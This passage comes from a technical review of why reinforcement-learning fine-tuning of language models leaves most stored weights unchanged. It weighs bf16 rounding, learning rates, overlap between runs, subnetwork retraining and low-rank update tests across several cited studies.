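| 0.00005 | 0.013 to 0.026 | 36% | 37% | 0% |

Runs with other seeds at the highest learning rate left up to 46% of weights unchanged. The last column compares the fp32 values before conversion to bf16. By that measure, three GRPO runs with master weights, at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00001, also left 0% unchanged.

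The limits fit the weight sizes that Miahi and Belilovsky measured in the same model. The median weight is 0.0114, slightly below the limit at the highest rate, where somewhat more than half of the weights moved. The 5th percentile is 0.0010, a little below the limit at the middle rate, where about a tenth moved.

Within each row, SFT and DPO left almost the same share of weights unchanged. At the lowest learning rate, SFT left a higher share unchanged than any of the released RL models did. A sparse update therefore does not prove that a model was trained with RL, at least when training keeps no master weights. Training without master weights also reduced the total movement of the weights. At the two lower learning rates, the same recipe with master weights moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far.

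Miahi and Belilovsky describe optimizer updates to fp32 master weights in their main text, but call the same experiments pure bf16 in an appendix. The difference matters little for the number of weights that stay unchanged between consecutive steps. In a further run on Qwen2.5-1.5B that kept master weights, more than 99.4% of the bf16 values stayed the same at each step.

The best evidence for a released model trained with master weights comes from a reproduction. Shiromani started from the published SFT checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and repeated Ai2's DPO stage using its published recipe, with 378,301 answer pairs, 2,955 steps and a peak learning rate of 0.0000025. He ran the stage twice with master weights, using a different data order each time. After he rounded the final weights to bf16, 47.8% of them in one run and 47.9% in the other were identical to the starting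 checkpoint, compared with 47.9% in Ai2's own DPO model.

The unchanged share is thus highly reproducible when the starting weights, recipe and number format are the same. Shiromani's Qwen2.5-0.5B runs with master weights had no measurable share of unchanged weights before rounding, so rounding probably accounts for nearly all of the 48% unchanged share.

An experiment with fp32 weights in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) supports the same reading for RL. Zhu and colleagues report that sparsity mostly vanished in that experiment and task performance did not improve. Miahi and Belilovsky make the stronger claim that training purely in fp32 eliminates sparsity.

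### What the rounded copy leaves out

Updates that rounding removes can still affect a model's behavior. In RL, a separate program often generates the answers from a bf16 copy of the weights while the optimizer updates the fp32 master weights. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, measured the gap between the two. With Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 0.000001, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bf16 values changed per step. The bf16 copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer, which is consistent with the 61 steps in the worked example.

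They also tested the effect of a single update. On 64 logic puzzles, one optimizer step raised the accuracy of an fp32 copy from 0.17 to 0.84, while the rounded copy stayed at 0.19 through three successive steps. The rounded copy included the few changes large enough to survive rounding, so the improvement must have depended on the changes that rounding removed. This is a small test on one type of puzzle, and the first step of an Adam run is unusual because nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate at once. Still, the result shows that weights counted as unchanged can be part of an update with a large effect.

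Their remedy is to round each master weight randomly to one of the two neighbouring bf16 values, with probabilities that make the average equal to the master weight, and to compute the training loss on the rounded copy. In 25 matched pairs of runs, this method scored more than one point higher in 18, within one point in 6 and lower in 1, with an average gain of 6.1 points. Most of their other comparisons used one seed per setting.

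Random rounding would also alter a sparsity count. If a weight has drifted by a tenth of the gap between adjacent bf16 values, rounding to nearest always returns the old value, but random rounding returns the next one 10% of the time. The same fp32 training run could therefore produce bf16 checkpoints with different shares of unchanged weights, depending on the rounding method.

Whether a delta is computed from the master weights or the exported copy matters for the same reason. Gao and Gao found that a saved fp32 master can score 12 to 50 points below its own bf16 export, because the export generated the training answers. The two deltas therefore describe models that can behave quite differently.

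### The thresholds in use

Whether a weight counts as unchanged depends on the threshold as well as on training and rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues use an absolute tolerance of 0.00001, Zhu and colleagues use a relative tolerance of 0.1%, and PRISM, a study of mid-training, uses 1%. The table shows how many bf16 gaps a weight can move and still count as unchanged.

| Weight near | One gap, as a share of the weight | Absolute 0.00001 | Relative 0.1% | Relative 1% |
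|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.48% | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.76% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.61% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.49% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The absolute tolerance affects only small weights. Below about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a move from one to the next is missed. A weight of 0.0001 can change by nearly 10% and still count as unchanged. Training can also change these small weights most easily in bf16, so the tolerance hides more changes than the number of small weights suggests.

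The relative tolerance of 0.1% is equivalent to a test for bitwise equality only in bf16 files, where adjacent values differ by more than 0.1%. In an fp32 file, a weight of 0.02 could drift by 0.00002, the sum of 20 steps of 0.000001 in the same direction, before it counted as changed.

With a 1% tolerance, a move to the neighbouring bf16 value never counts as a change, whatever the size of the weight. Shiromani's measurements indicate how much this matters. In four released deltas, he set every change smaller than two bf16 gaps to zero and counted again.

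| Delta | Unchanged as released | Unchanged without one-gap changes |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B DPO | 48% | 75% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct DPO | 67% | 86% |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 76% | 92% |
| Tülu 3 8B RLVR | 79% | 93% |

In each case, more than half of the changed weights moved by a single gap. A 1% tolerance would therefore give shares at least as high as those in the last column for the same files. Yet together the one-gap changes make up about half of the OLMo 2 delta's squared norm and nearly three quarters of the Tülu DPO delta's.

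The absolute tolerance should have a milder effect, because few weights are smaller than 0.002. For Tülu 3 8B DPO, it raises the unchanged share from about 76% to 81.4%. The threshold therefore may not fully explain the 24-point gap between the two published counts for DeepScaleR. Judging by the percentiles that Miahi and Belilovsky report, the tolerance can hide a bf16 change in only about 6% of the weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of the same family and size as DeepScaleR. Unless the distilled model has far more small weights, the two teams probably also differed in something else, such as the format of the files they compared.

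### Whether rounding is the cause or an amplifier

Zhu et al. and Miahi and Belilovsky agree that rounding can leave weights unchanged when updates are small, but they disagree about how much of the sparsity in RL updates this explains. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the sparsity to bf16 combined with the low learning rates that RL needs to stay stable. Zhu et al. argue that RL consistently favors certain regions of the weights. In their view, updates outside those regions are tiny, and bf16 only makes this bias look like sparsity.

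The evidence favours rounding as the explanation for the number of unchanged weights. Both accounts predict the loss of sparsity that Zhu and colleagues saw at a higher learning rate, though they give no figures for it in their main text. The fp32 experiments and the DPO reproduction link the unchanged weights to rounding more directly.

Checkpoints are compared using rounded values, so weights can appear unchanged even when training preserves small updates in fp32. Shiromani's DPO runs kept fp32 master weights, but 48% of the weights were still unchanged after rounding. Zhu and colleagues object that precision alone cannot explain the unchanged weights because verl, a widely used RL program, keeps its optimizer states and gradient sums in fp32, but this shows only that small updates are kept during training.

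Rounding can account for the unchanged weights only if updates partly cancel out. If Adam had moved a weight by the full learning rate in the same direction throughout that DPO stage, the weight would have moved about 0.0037, some 60 times the drift needed to change the stored value of a weight near 0.02. If the updates had random signs, the typical drift would have been roughly 0.00008, close to the 0.000061 needed. It is therefore plausible that around half the weights would stay unchanged even if training did not target particular weights. This estimate is rough because it ignores the range of weight sizes and the smaller steps Adam takes when gradients are noisy.

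Zhu and colleagues have better evidence about where the changes occur, since five RL models shared stripes of changed weights. They also tracked one of their own runs and found that the rows and columns with the most changes at step 240 still stood out at steps 720 and 1,200, while the total number of changed weights grew. Updates accumulating in the master weights would produce that growth. The stable pattern could reflect a bias in the updates, but rounding also contributes to it by favouring changes in small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that RL changes the smallest weights more often than chance would predict.

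Comparing the fp32 deltas of several runs, or measuring the overlap within groups of similarly sized weights, would help distinguish the two explanations. The overlap figures for released models come from neither method. Zhu and colleagues test the bias more directly by rotating parts of the model before training.

Learning rate and rounding also don't fully explain the contrast between training methods. In Shiromani's runs with master weights, SFT moved the model about four times as far as DPO at the lowest learning rate, twice as far at the middle one and 1.2 times as far at the highest, in the same number of steps. Adam limits the size of each step in the same way for both methods, so the DPO updates must have been smaller within that limit or cancelled out more often. DPO would therefore generally leave more weights unchanged than SFT after conversion to bf16, even at the same learning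 rate.

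## Training experiments on why RL updates are sparse

Rounding explains how a small update can leave a stored weight unchanged, but not why RL updates are small or why separate runs change many of the same weights. Several teams have looked for the causes by altering parts of training, such as the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, the source of the answers it trains on, or which weights training can change.

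### Penalties and the model's own answers

Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL left most weights unchanged even without a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Many RL algorithms include this penalty, which discourages large changes in behaviour and so might also keep most weights in place. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. SimPO doesn't use the penalty, and the four SimPO models in their appendix kept 76% to 91% of their weights unchanged.

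The experiments also rule out gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set size, as the cause of the sparse updates. One reason to expect this is that Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, which cancels most of the rescaling.

Their preferred explanation is that a model's weights need little adjustment when it trains on text it would probably have written anyway. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) makes a related argument about behaviour. It holds that RL gives feedback on text the current model produces, and so changes its behaviour in contexts it already reaches, whereas SFT can train it to continue text it would never have begun.

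To test the idea, Mukherjee and colleagues looked at SFT on a model's own answers. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest by ordinary SFT. This left 91.2% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights unchanged. RAFT++, a version that draws fresh answers as the model improves, left 69.4% unchanged. SFT can therefore produce updates as sparse as those of RL.

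That doesn't establish the data as the cause. The table with these results gives no learning rates or step counts, and in Shiromani's SFT runs without master weights, raising only the learning rate cut the share of unchanged weights from 99% to 36%. If the data were the cause, RAFT++ should also have changed fewer weights than a single round of sampling, because it keeps its data closer to the current model. It changed about three and a half times as many, perhaps because it trained for longer. Nobody can verify the starting checkpoints of the DPO models whose dense updates were attributed to unfamiliar data.

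Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that unfamiliar text makes updates dense. They trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT model with DPO on two datasets. Training on Tülu's own preference data left 63.3% of the weights unchanged. Training on maths answers from the PRIME project, which judging by the dataset's name came from the Qwen-based Eurus-2 model, left 85.4% unchanged, although the explanation predicts that this less familiar data would change more weights. The datasets probably differ in size, so the number of training steps could explain the result, but the evidence for the explanation has the same weakness.

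Familiar text may produce small gradients, but Adam divides by gradient size, so uniformly small gradients produce steps as large as uniformly large ones. For the proposed mechanism to work, a model's own answers would also have to make the gradients less consistent, so that successive steps cancel out.

### Distillation on the student's own text

RL and SFT differ in both the source of the text and the training signal, so comparing them can't show which difference matters for sparsity. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers, as in RL, but a teacher model supplies target probabilities for every token, which is closer to the detailed signal of SFT.

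*Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the three methods using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the reference. It counted a weight as unchanged if the weight moved by at most 0.00001. DeepScaleR and JustRL are RL models trained from that reference, and each also served as a teacher.

| Training | Text | Signal | Unchanged | Relative displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
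| Distillation from DeepScaleR | Student's own | Every token | 83.0% | 0.05% |
| DeepScaleR | Model's own | Reward | 77.9% | 0.07% |
| Distillation from JustRL | Student's own | Every token | 69.8% | 0.12% |
| JustRL | Model's own | Reward | 34.7% | 0.50% |
| SFT, JustRL comparison | Fixed | Every token | 29.0% | 0.72% |
| SFT, DeepScaleR comparison | Fixed | Every token | 26.6% | 0.83% |

Distillation gave sparse updates without any reward for correct answers, so a sparse update does not require a sparse reward. The seven distilled models in the study, which include a vision-language model and an agent, kept 64% to 83% of their weights unchanged. JustRL, which Yu and colleagues call atypical, fits the data explanation poorly because it trained on its own text and still changed nearly as many weights as SFT did.

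In all six rows, the share of unchanged weights falls as displacement rises, regardless of method. The same pattern holds, with small exceptions, across all 13 pairs of models in the study. The count of unchanged weights therefore adds little information beyond displacement, and the open question is why some runs produce less displacement.

In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B themselves with SFT, distillation and RLVR. SFT left 8.1% of the weights bit-for-bit unchanged, distillation 51.6% and RLVR 77.2%. Their published settings show that the runs differed in much more than the training method.

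| | SFT | Distillation | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Qwen3-8B-Base | The SFT model | The SFT model |
| Peak learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Training steps | 5,375 | 299 | 1,023 |
| Batch size | 256 | 64 | 512 |
| Unchanged | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |

SFT had ten times the peak learning rate and at least five times as many steps as the other two, so its low figure is weak evidence about the effect of the text's source. Distillation and RLVR were more closely matched, since both started from the same weights, used the same maths prompts and learning rate, and trained on the student's own answers. Distillation still changed about twice as many weights in fewer steps. The training signal can therefore matter a good deal even when the text comes from the student, although the different batch sizes leave some doubt. Distillation does not always change more weights than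 RL, since distillation from DeepScaleR changed slightly fewer than DeepScaleR's own RL training.

Shen and colleagues also repeated distillation with answers that the current student had not sampled, keeping the objective the same. The update became only modestly larger, and its effective dimension followed the same trajectory. If on-policy text were the main thing keeping updates small, this change should have made the update somewhat more like one from SFT. They report norm and rank for this test rather than the share of unchanged weights, and off-policy text can still be close to what a student would write. Even so, the test is better controlled than the comparison of released models, and it gives the data explanation little support.

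### Duration

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the share of unchanged parameters declined gradually across 21 checkpoints from a PRIME run and showed signs of converging at about 80%. They infer that duration matters mainly early in training, since the much longer DeepSeek-R1-Zero run left a similar share unchanged.

A sparsity curve can flatten without approaching a floor. If the steps have random signs, a run has to be four times as long for its weights to drift twice as far, so the share of changed weights would keep rising, but more and more slowly.

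Their own DPO runs suggest that the number of updates still affects sparsity well after the start of training. One pass over Tülu's preference data in batches of 32 left 63.3% of the weights unchanged, compared with 81.4% for the released Tülu 3 DPO model, which started from the same SFT checkpoint. A batch size of 32 gives four times as many updates per pass as the 128 they use elsewhere to train this model. They don't report the learning rate for the smaller-batch run, so the gap can't be attributed to the number of updates alone.

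Consecutive PRIME checkpoints differed in about 7% of the weights. Over twenty such intervals, the changes add up to 140% of the number of weights in the model, but only about 20% of the weights differed from their initial values at the end. Many weights must therefore have changed repeatedly or returned to their old values, as in the GRPO runs of Miahi and Belilovsky.

### Retraining only the changed weights

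If RL changes a fifth of the weights, training that fifth alone might be enough. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with DPO and PRIME:

1. Train all the weights and save the final model.
2. Mark every weight whose final value differs from its starting value.
3. Go back to the starting model and train again with the same data, settings and number of updates, but set the gradient of every unmarked weight to zero at each step.
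4. Compare the two final models.

The restricted models scored slightly higher than the full ones, 41.9 against 40.3 on average for DPO and 72.2 against 69.8 for PRIME. The two DPO models had 94.0% of their weights equal within the usual tolerance of 0.00001, and the two PRIME models had 90.5%. The authors conjecture that training the subnetwork alone produces nearly the same model as full training, in both weights and scores.

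Most of that agreement comes from the experiment's design. An unmarked weight keeps its starting value in the restricted run and ends at or very near that value in the full run, so it has to match. If the DPO run left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, like the released Tülu model, the remaining 12.6 points of agreement come from the 18.6% of weights that were free to move, about two thirds of which matched. For PRIME, with 77.0% unchanged, the same calculation gives 59%. The two runs therefore do agree on many of the weights that were free to move, but at much lower rates than the overall 94.0% and 90.5%.

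Mukherjee and colleagues add that the two models are identical at a tolerance of 0.0001. At the learning rate of 0.0000005 in these runs, a weight needs 200 full-size steps in the same direction to move that far. The starting model might also match the final one at this tolerance, but they do not report that comparison.

### Random subnetworks

The restricted runs also lacked a control that trained a different set of weights. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, chose the trainable weights at random before training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems and a name-sorting task. They tried 20 random selections of 1% of the weights, and nearly all matched or beat full training. Any two selections shared about 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected by chance. Results held up, with slight losses in places,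 down to 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01%. Training only the first or last layer worked less well than training a random selection.

These runs needed much higher learning rates: 0.0001 with 1% of the weights free and 0.001 with 0.1% free, against 0.000001 for full training. Adewuyi and colleagues call this a puzzle, but Adam's step rule suggests an answer. If each free weight moves by about η in the helpful direction, the gain from one step is roughly

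$$\text{gain} \approx \eta \sum_{i \in S} |g_i|,$$

where *S* is the set of free weights and *gᵢ* is the gradient of weight *i*. A random 1% of the weights contributes about 1% of the sum, so the learning rate has to be 100 times as high for the same gain. At 0.001% it would have to be 100,000 times as high. They used 5,000 to 10,000 times the normal rate there, which may be part of the reason for the failure.

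When the compensation makes 1% of the weights each move 100 times as far, the whole step is about ten times as long as in full training. Training collapsed more often in the restricted runs, as one would expect from longer steps. The experiments used models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and ran for at most 150 steps, so they don't show that random selections would work in a long run on varied tasks.

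Still, the subnetwork experiment does not show that RL needs the weights it changes. Retraining those weights gave good scores, but training a tiny random selection can do as well. Scoring higher than full training is not evidence either, since some random selections also did so.

The choice of weights may matter more when the learning rate stays the same. Yu and colleagues repeated the subnetwork experiment with distillation and added a comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen weights. On maths problems, accuracy peaked at 35.5% when all weights were trained, 35.1% when only the previously changed weights were trained, and 32.9% when only the random ones were. For a vision-language model, the peaks were 55.7%, 54.2% and 52.3%. Weights that changed in the full run are likely to have gradients that consistently point in one direction, so they would contribute more to the sum above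 than random weights do.

Zhu and colleagues found a smaller and less certain advantage in RL. They selected about 74% of the weights in a 1.5B model's linear layers, favouring small weights, without using any earlier training run. After 500 steps, training only these weights gave an average score of 58.4 on four maths tests, compared with 56.9 for a random selection of the same size and 58.6 for full training. Almost all of the gap between the two selections comes from AIME24, which has 30 problems. On the other three tests, they were within half a point of each other.

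Only a weaker version of the original claim still holds. The changed weights are enough to reproduce most of the training gain, and they seem to be a more efficient choice than random weights at an ordinary learning rate, but the model can also learn the task through other weights.

### Overlap between separate runs

The subnetwork could still be special in another way if different runs changed the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT twice with DPO, changing only the random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with the 36.7% expected if the changes were independent and uniformly distributed.

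Overlap stayed above chance when the method or the data changed as well. A PRIME run changed 59.1% of the weights that a DPO run from the same Eurus model changed, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues also found above-chance overlap among five RL models with a common 1.5B reference. Yu and colleagues found that 67.5% of the weights changed by distillation from DeepScaleR had also changed in DeepScaleR's own RL training, three times the chance level.

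### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues attribute the overlap to a bias that comes from the pretrained model rather than from the data or the RL algorithm. Their theory has three steps, which they call gates.

The first gate limits the size of each update. An RL step reweights answers the model already gives, so its output probabilities change only a little. Many algorithms also clip the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which has a similar effect when there is no KL penalty. This is why the theory is compatible with the GRPO runs that left nearly the same share of weights unchanged with and without the penalty. If one step changes the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most *K*, the size of the weight update satisfies approximately

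$$\|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}},$$

where μ is the least curvature among the directions the update uses, that is, the weakest response of the output to a change in the weights. If some of those directions barely affect the output, μ is close to zero and the limit is very loose. It also applies to one step at a time. In a run without a penalty, Zhu and colleagues found that the KL divergence from the starting model kept rising.

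Zhu and colleagues argue that, at the second gate, the pretrained model's structure steers the limited update away from directions in which the output is very sensitive and toward those in which the model can change safely. They can't measure this sensitivity directly in a large model, so they use "principal weights" as a proxy. These are the entries that are largest after a matrix has been reduced to its strongest singular directions. RL changed fewer principal weights, and more weights with small values, than would be expected by chance.

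The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides the small updates outside the favoured regions.

Zhu and colleagues' proofs support the first gate better than the second. They show that a small update can rotate a matrix's leading directions only slightly, but this holds for any update of the same size, including one from SFT. The evidence for steering therefore depends on where the changes occur, which rounding also affects. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight has to move further before its stored value changes.

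### Whether weight size and rounding could produce the overlap

In measurements by Shen and colleagues, small weights were more likely to change visibly than large ones. Based on their averages, RLVR changed roughly 68% of the smallest 30% of weights and 11% of the rest. Distillation changed about 83% of the small weights and 31% of the rest, and SFT changed about 99% and 90%. Visible changes spread from small weights to larger ones as the total movement grows, which is expected from rounding.

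Two runs that both change mainly small weights will overlap more than uniform chance, even if neither has any preference of its own. A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose that the weights follow a bell curve around zero, that every weight drifts by a random amount of the same typical size, independently in each run, and that its stored value changes if the drift exceeds half the bf16 gap. Let *p*(*w*) be the probability that a weight of size *w* changes. The expected share of run A's changed weights that run B also changes is then

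$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_A(w)\,p_B(w)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_A(w)\,]},$$

where 𝔼 is the average over all weights. If the gap is treated as a fixed fraction of the weight, the result depends only on the share of weights that each run changed.

| Changed in run A | Also changed in run B | Uniform chance | Rounding model | Observed | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one seed | DPO, another seed | 36.7% | 63% | 60.5% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
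| DPO on PRIME data | DPO on Tülu data | 36.7% | 83% | 67.1% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| DPO | PRIME | 23.0% | 75% | 59.1% | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Distillation from DeepScaleR | DeepScaleR's RL training | 22.1% | 67% | 67.5% | Yu and colleagues |
| Distillation, one dataset | Distillation, another dataset | 30.0% | 61% | 71.9% | Yu and colleagues |

For their five models, Zhu and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of weights changed in both runs by the number changed in either. The observed ratio was 0.58. The rounding model gives about 0.55, and choosing weights uniformly at random would give 0.43. Weight size and rounding could therefore account for most of the overlap, though in some comparisons the rounding model gives a higher ratio than the one observed.

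The model is crude because real weights don't follow a single bell curve and their drifts differ in size. The tolerance of 0.00001 also hides some changes in the smallest weights, which would lower the calculated values in the table. That could explain part of the excess in the second and third rows, and would leave slightly more for a real bias to explain in the fourth. The last row exceeds the model most clearly. Both of its runs learned from the same teacher, JustRL, which may have pulled many weights in the same direction.

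Uniform chance is therefore too low a baseline for overlap. Overlap is evidence of a bias in training only to the extent that it exceeds what weights of the same magnitude would show without that bias.

### The rotation experiment

Zhu and colleagues tried to find out why RL updates are sparse by changing the pretrained model's weights without changing what it computes. An attention head has a value matrix, which extracts information from earlier tokens, and an output matrix, which passes that information on. They multiplied the value matrix by a random rotation and applied a matching rotation to the output matrix to cancel it out. They also shuffled the order of the attention heads.

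Zhu and colleagues applied both changes to layer 20 of Qwen3-4B-Base and only the rotation to layer 25. They then trained the altered model with RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from a run on the original model. Overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. They take this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained model's geometry creates the bias.

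The experiment shows that the pattern depends on the weights themselves, since the overlap should have survived if the layout of the network or the training program favoured fixed positions in each matrix. But it does not distinguish between steering and rounding as the cause. The rotation mixes the entries within each head, so a position that held a small weight may now hold a large one, and the overlap should disappear under the rounding account too. The rotation also leaves the matrix's singular values unchanged, which makes it an odd way to destroy geometry in the theory's sense.

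Shuffling the heads is even less informative, because it moves each head's weights to new positions in the matrix. Overlap at fixed positions could fall to chance even if the bias were fully intact and RL changed exactly the same weights inside each head. Putting the heads back in their original order before the comparison would solve this problem. For the rotated layers, it would be useful to check whether the new changes follow the new positions of the small weights, and whether two runs that both start from the rotated model overlap more than those positions explain.

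## Rank and singular directions of the update

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates of four RL models had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank, so training changed the weight matrices in almost every possible direction. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest singular direction of each matrix's update, and the resulting models reached on average 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Both findings can be true of the same update, because a direction can count towards the rank and still have little effect on the model's answers.

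### Exact, effective and functional rank

The exact rank of the delta counts all directions with nonzero singular values equally, even one whose singular value is a thousandth of the largest. Effective rank is the smallest number of singular directions needed to reach a set share of the delta's squared norm, such as 95%.

Functional rank is a convenient name for what Cai and colleagues measure, though they don't use the term. It is the smallest number of directions that reproduces the trained model's performance:

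$$k_{\text{func}} = \min\{\,k : P(W_{\text{ref}} + \alpha_k \Delta_k) \ge \rho\, P(W_{\text{new}})\,\}.$$

Δₖ is the part of the delta in its *k* strongest singular directions, *P* is the score on some test, ρ is the share of the score to reproduce, and αₖ is an optional scale factor. The result can change with the test, ρ and αₖ.

The exact, effective and functional ranks of an update can differ greatly. In a model that Cai and colleagues trained with DAPO, the strongest direction accounted for an average of 19.3% of the norm of a matrix's delta, or about 3.7% of its squared norm. If the rest of a 4,096-by-4,096 delta looked like random noise and had no effect on the model's answers, the exact rank would be 4,096, the effective rank at 95% would be about 2,500, and the functional rank would be 1.

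### The rank-1 replacement test

Cai and colleagues run the test on a finished RL model as follows:

1. Subtract the starting model's weights from the RL model's weights, one matrix at a time.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each delta and keep only the strongest piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ.
3. Multiply that piece by a factor α, so that its norm equals the norm of the full delta.
4. Add the result to the starting matrix and test the model.

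The factor in the third step is

$$\alpha = \frac{\|\Delta\|}{\sigma_1}.$$

Cai and colleagues call this norm the L2 norm, which for matrices often means the largest singular value. With that norm, α would equal 1 and the rescaling would have no effect. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, write the same formula with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which makes sense here.

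If the strongest direction has 19.3% of the norm, α is about 5, so the rescaling makes that direction about five times as strong as training did. Ye and colleagues state that without rescaling it would be too weak to have an effect. When Cai and colleagues varied the strength, accuracy rose quickly and peaked at about 0.7 times the full rescaling, which for this DAPO model would still be more than three times the trained strength. The test therefore shows that the strongest direction can produce the gain when amplified, but not how much of the gain it provides in the RL model itself, where it is weaker and acts alongside many others. Cai and colleagues also tested other directions one at a time, and several with large singular values improved reasoning substantially, though less than the strongest did.

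The 99.17% is a share of the trained model's accuracy, some of which the starting model already had. Even if the starting model scored 70% as high as the trained one, a rank-1 model at 99.17% would still have recovered about 97% of the gain. The result also extends beyond maths. After Qwen3-4B-Base trained by playing a simplified form of poker against itself, it won 65% of games against a Gemini model, and its rank-1 version won 62%.

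One reason so little of the update is enough may be that the base model needs little change. Cai and colleagues took the first 20 tokens of the rank-1 model's answers, roughly the first sentence, and had the unmodified base model continue from there. Its accuracy came close to that of the fully trained model. Much of the gain on these tests may therefore come from starting an answer differently, which is a simpler change than learning new mathematics.

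### Comparison with SFT and distillation

Cai and colleagues report that SFT updates fail the replacement test, and treat this as a difference between RL and SFT. They also measured how much performance on MATH-500 remained when they kept only the strongest directions.

| Training | Average update norm | Strongest direction's share of norm | Rank 1 | Top 10% of directions | Top 50% | Top 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
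| RL (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.42% | 62.25% | 74.5% | 88.25% | 93.25% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.46 | 10.45% | 56.4% | 71.5% | 80.25% | 89.25% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 4% | 12.25% | 46.75% |
| Distillation on fixed text | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 3% | 3.5% | 23.25% |

The rank-1 result falls steadily as the update norm rises, so update size could explain the ranking. The strongest direction's share of the norm explains it less well, since distillation on fixed text has the worst result despite having a higher share than DPO.

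Rescaling is also riskier when the update is large. The SFT update is about a thousand times as large as the DAPO update, and the test puts the SFT update's entire norm into one direction, making that direction about 13 times as strong. If the percentages are shares of the trained model's accuracy, as they are elsewhere in the study, a base model that solves some problems would score above zero with no update. A result of 2.5% would then suggest that the replacement damaged the model.

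SFT and RL also used different learning rates (0.00001 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL) and different stopping rules. A fairer comparison would use SFT and RL updates of the same size. The low result for SFT even with 90% of its directions also needs explaining, because the missing 10% are the weakest and should hold very little of the norm.

### Forecasting the strongest direction

Cai and colleagues also claim that the strongest direction develops almost linearly during RL. They fitted a linear relationship between its output side and the model's accuracy at successive checkpoints, with an average R² of 0.914. This is weak evidence because each direction has thousands of coordinates and a run has far fewer checkpoints. If the direction drifts steadily while accuracy rises steadily, R² will be high.

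A better test is to forecast the final rank-1 update from early training. Using the first 40% of a DAPO run on Qwen3-8B-Base, the forecast raised the average score from 46.3 to 53.3, compared with 53.4 after the full run. For GRPO, the score rose from 45.3 to 49.4, compared with 51.5 after the full run. The paper's tables don't include the simplest alternative, multiplying the whole early update by a constant, so part of the gain might come from taking a longer step in roughly the right direction.

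### How rounding can raise the rank

Suppose training adds 0.00002 to every entry of a 3-by-3 matrix. The diagonal weights are near 0.002 and the others are near 0.02, and all of them start exactly at bf16 values. At these sizes, the update is large enough to change the stored values of the diagonal weights, each by one bf16 gap, but not those of the others:

$$0.00002\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; 0.0000153\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

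The original update has rank 1, but rounding gives the stored update rank 3. Its three singular values are equal, so its effective rank at 95% is also 3, and the strongest direction's share of the squared norm falls from 100% to a third. Rounding can also lower the rank, since the stored update would have been zero if all nine weights had been near 0.02.

Mukherjee and colleagues computed their ranks from bf16 checkpoints, so the nearly full rank they found doesn't show that the updates were high-rank before rounding. If 5% of the entries in a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix change at scattered positions, each row has about 205 changes, and the delta almost certainly has full or nearly full rank. Nearly full rank is therefore expected from the sparse updates in released models and adds little information. Mukherjee and colleagues contrast these updates with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank addition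 to each matrix, but a low-rank update could also look full-rank after rounding.

Other causes can raise the update's rank before any rounding. Different training examples push the weights in different directions, and Adam scales every entry of the gradient separately, which generally turns a low-rank gradient into a higher-rank update. Comparing the update's rank in a run's fp32 master weights with its rank in their bf16 copy would show how much rounding adds.

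### Robot-control models

In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Park and colleagues (September 2026) describe what may be a case of precision raising the rank. They study models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and they attribute high-rank noise in checkpoints of GR00T, one of these model families, to low-precision training.

They studied the modules that signal how far the model has got in turning random noise into a movement. In another model, π0.5, RL updates to these modules had an effective rank of 6 to 30, compared with 250 to 650 for imitation of demonstrations, the robotics counterpart of SFT. They then kept only the four strongest directions of each update to these modules, or removed only those four. They do not mention rescaling what remained. The table gives success rates in percent, with the rest of the model at its values before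 RL.

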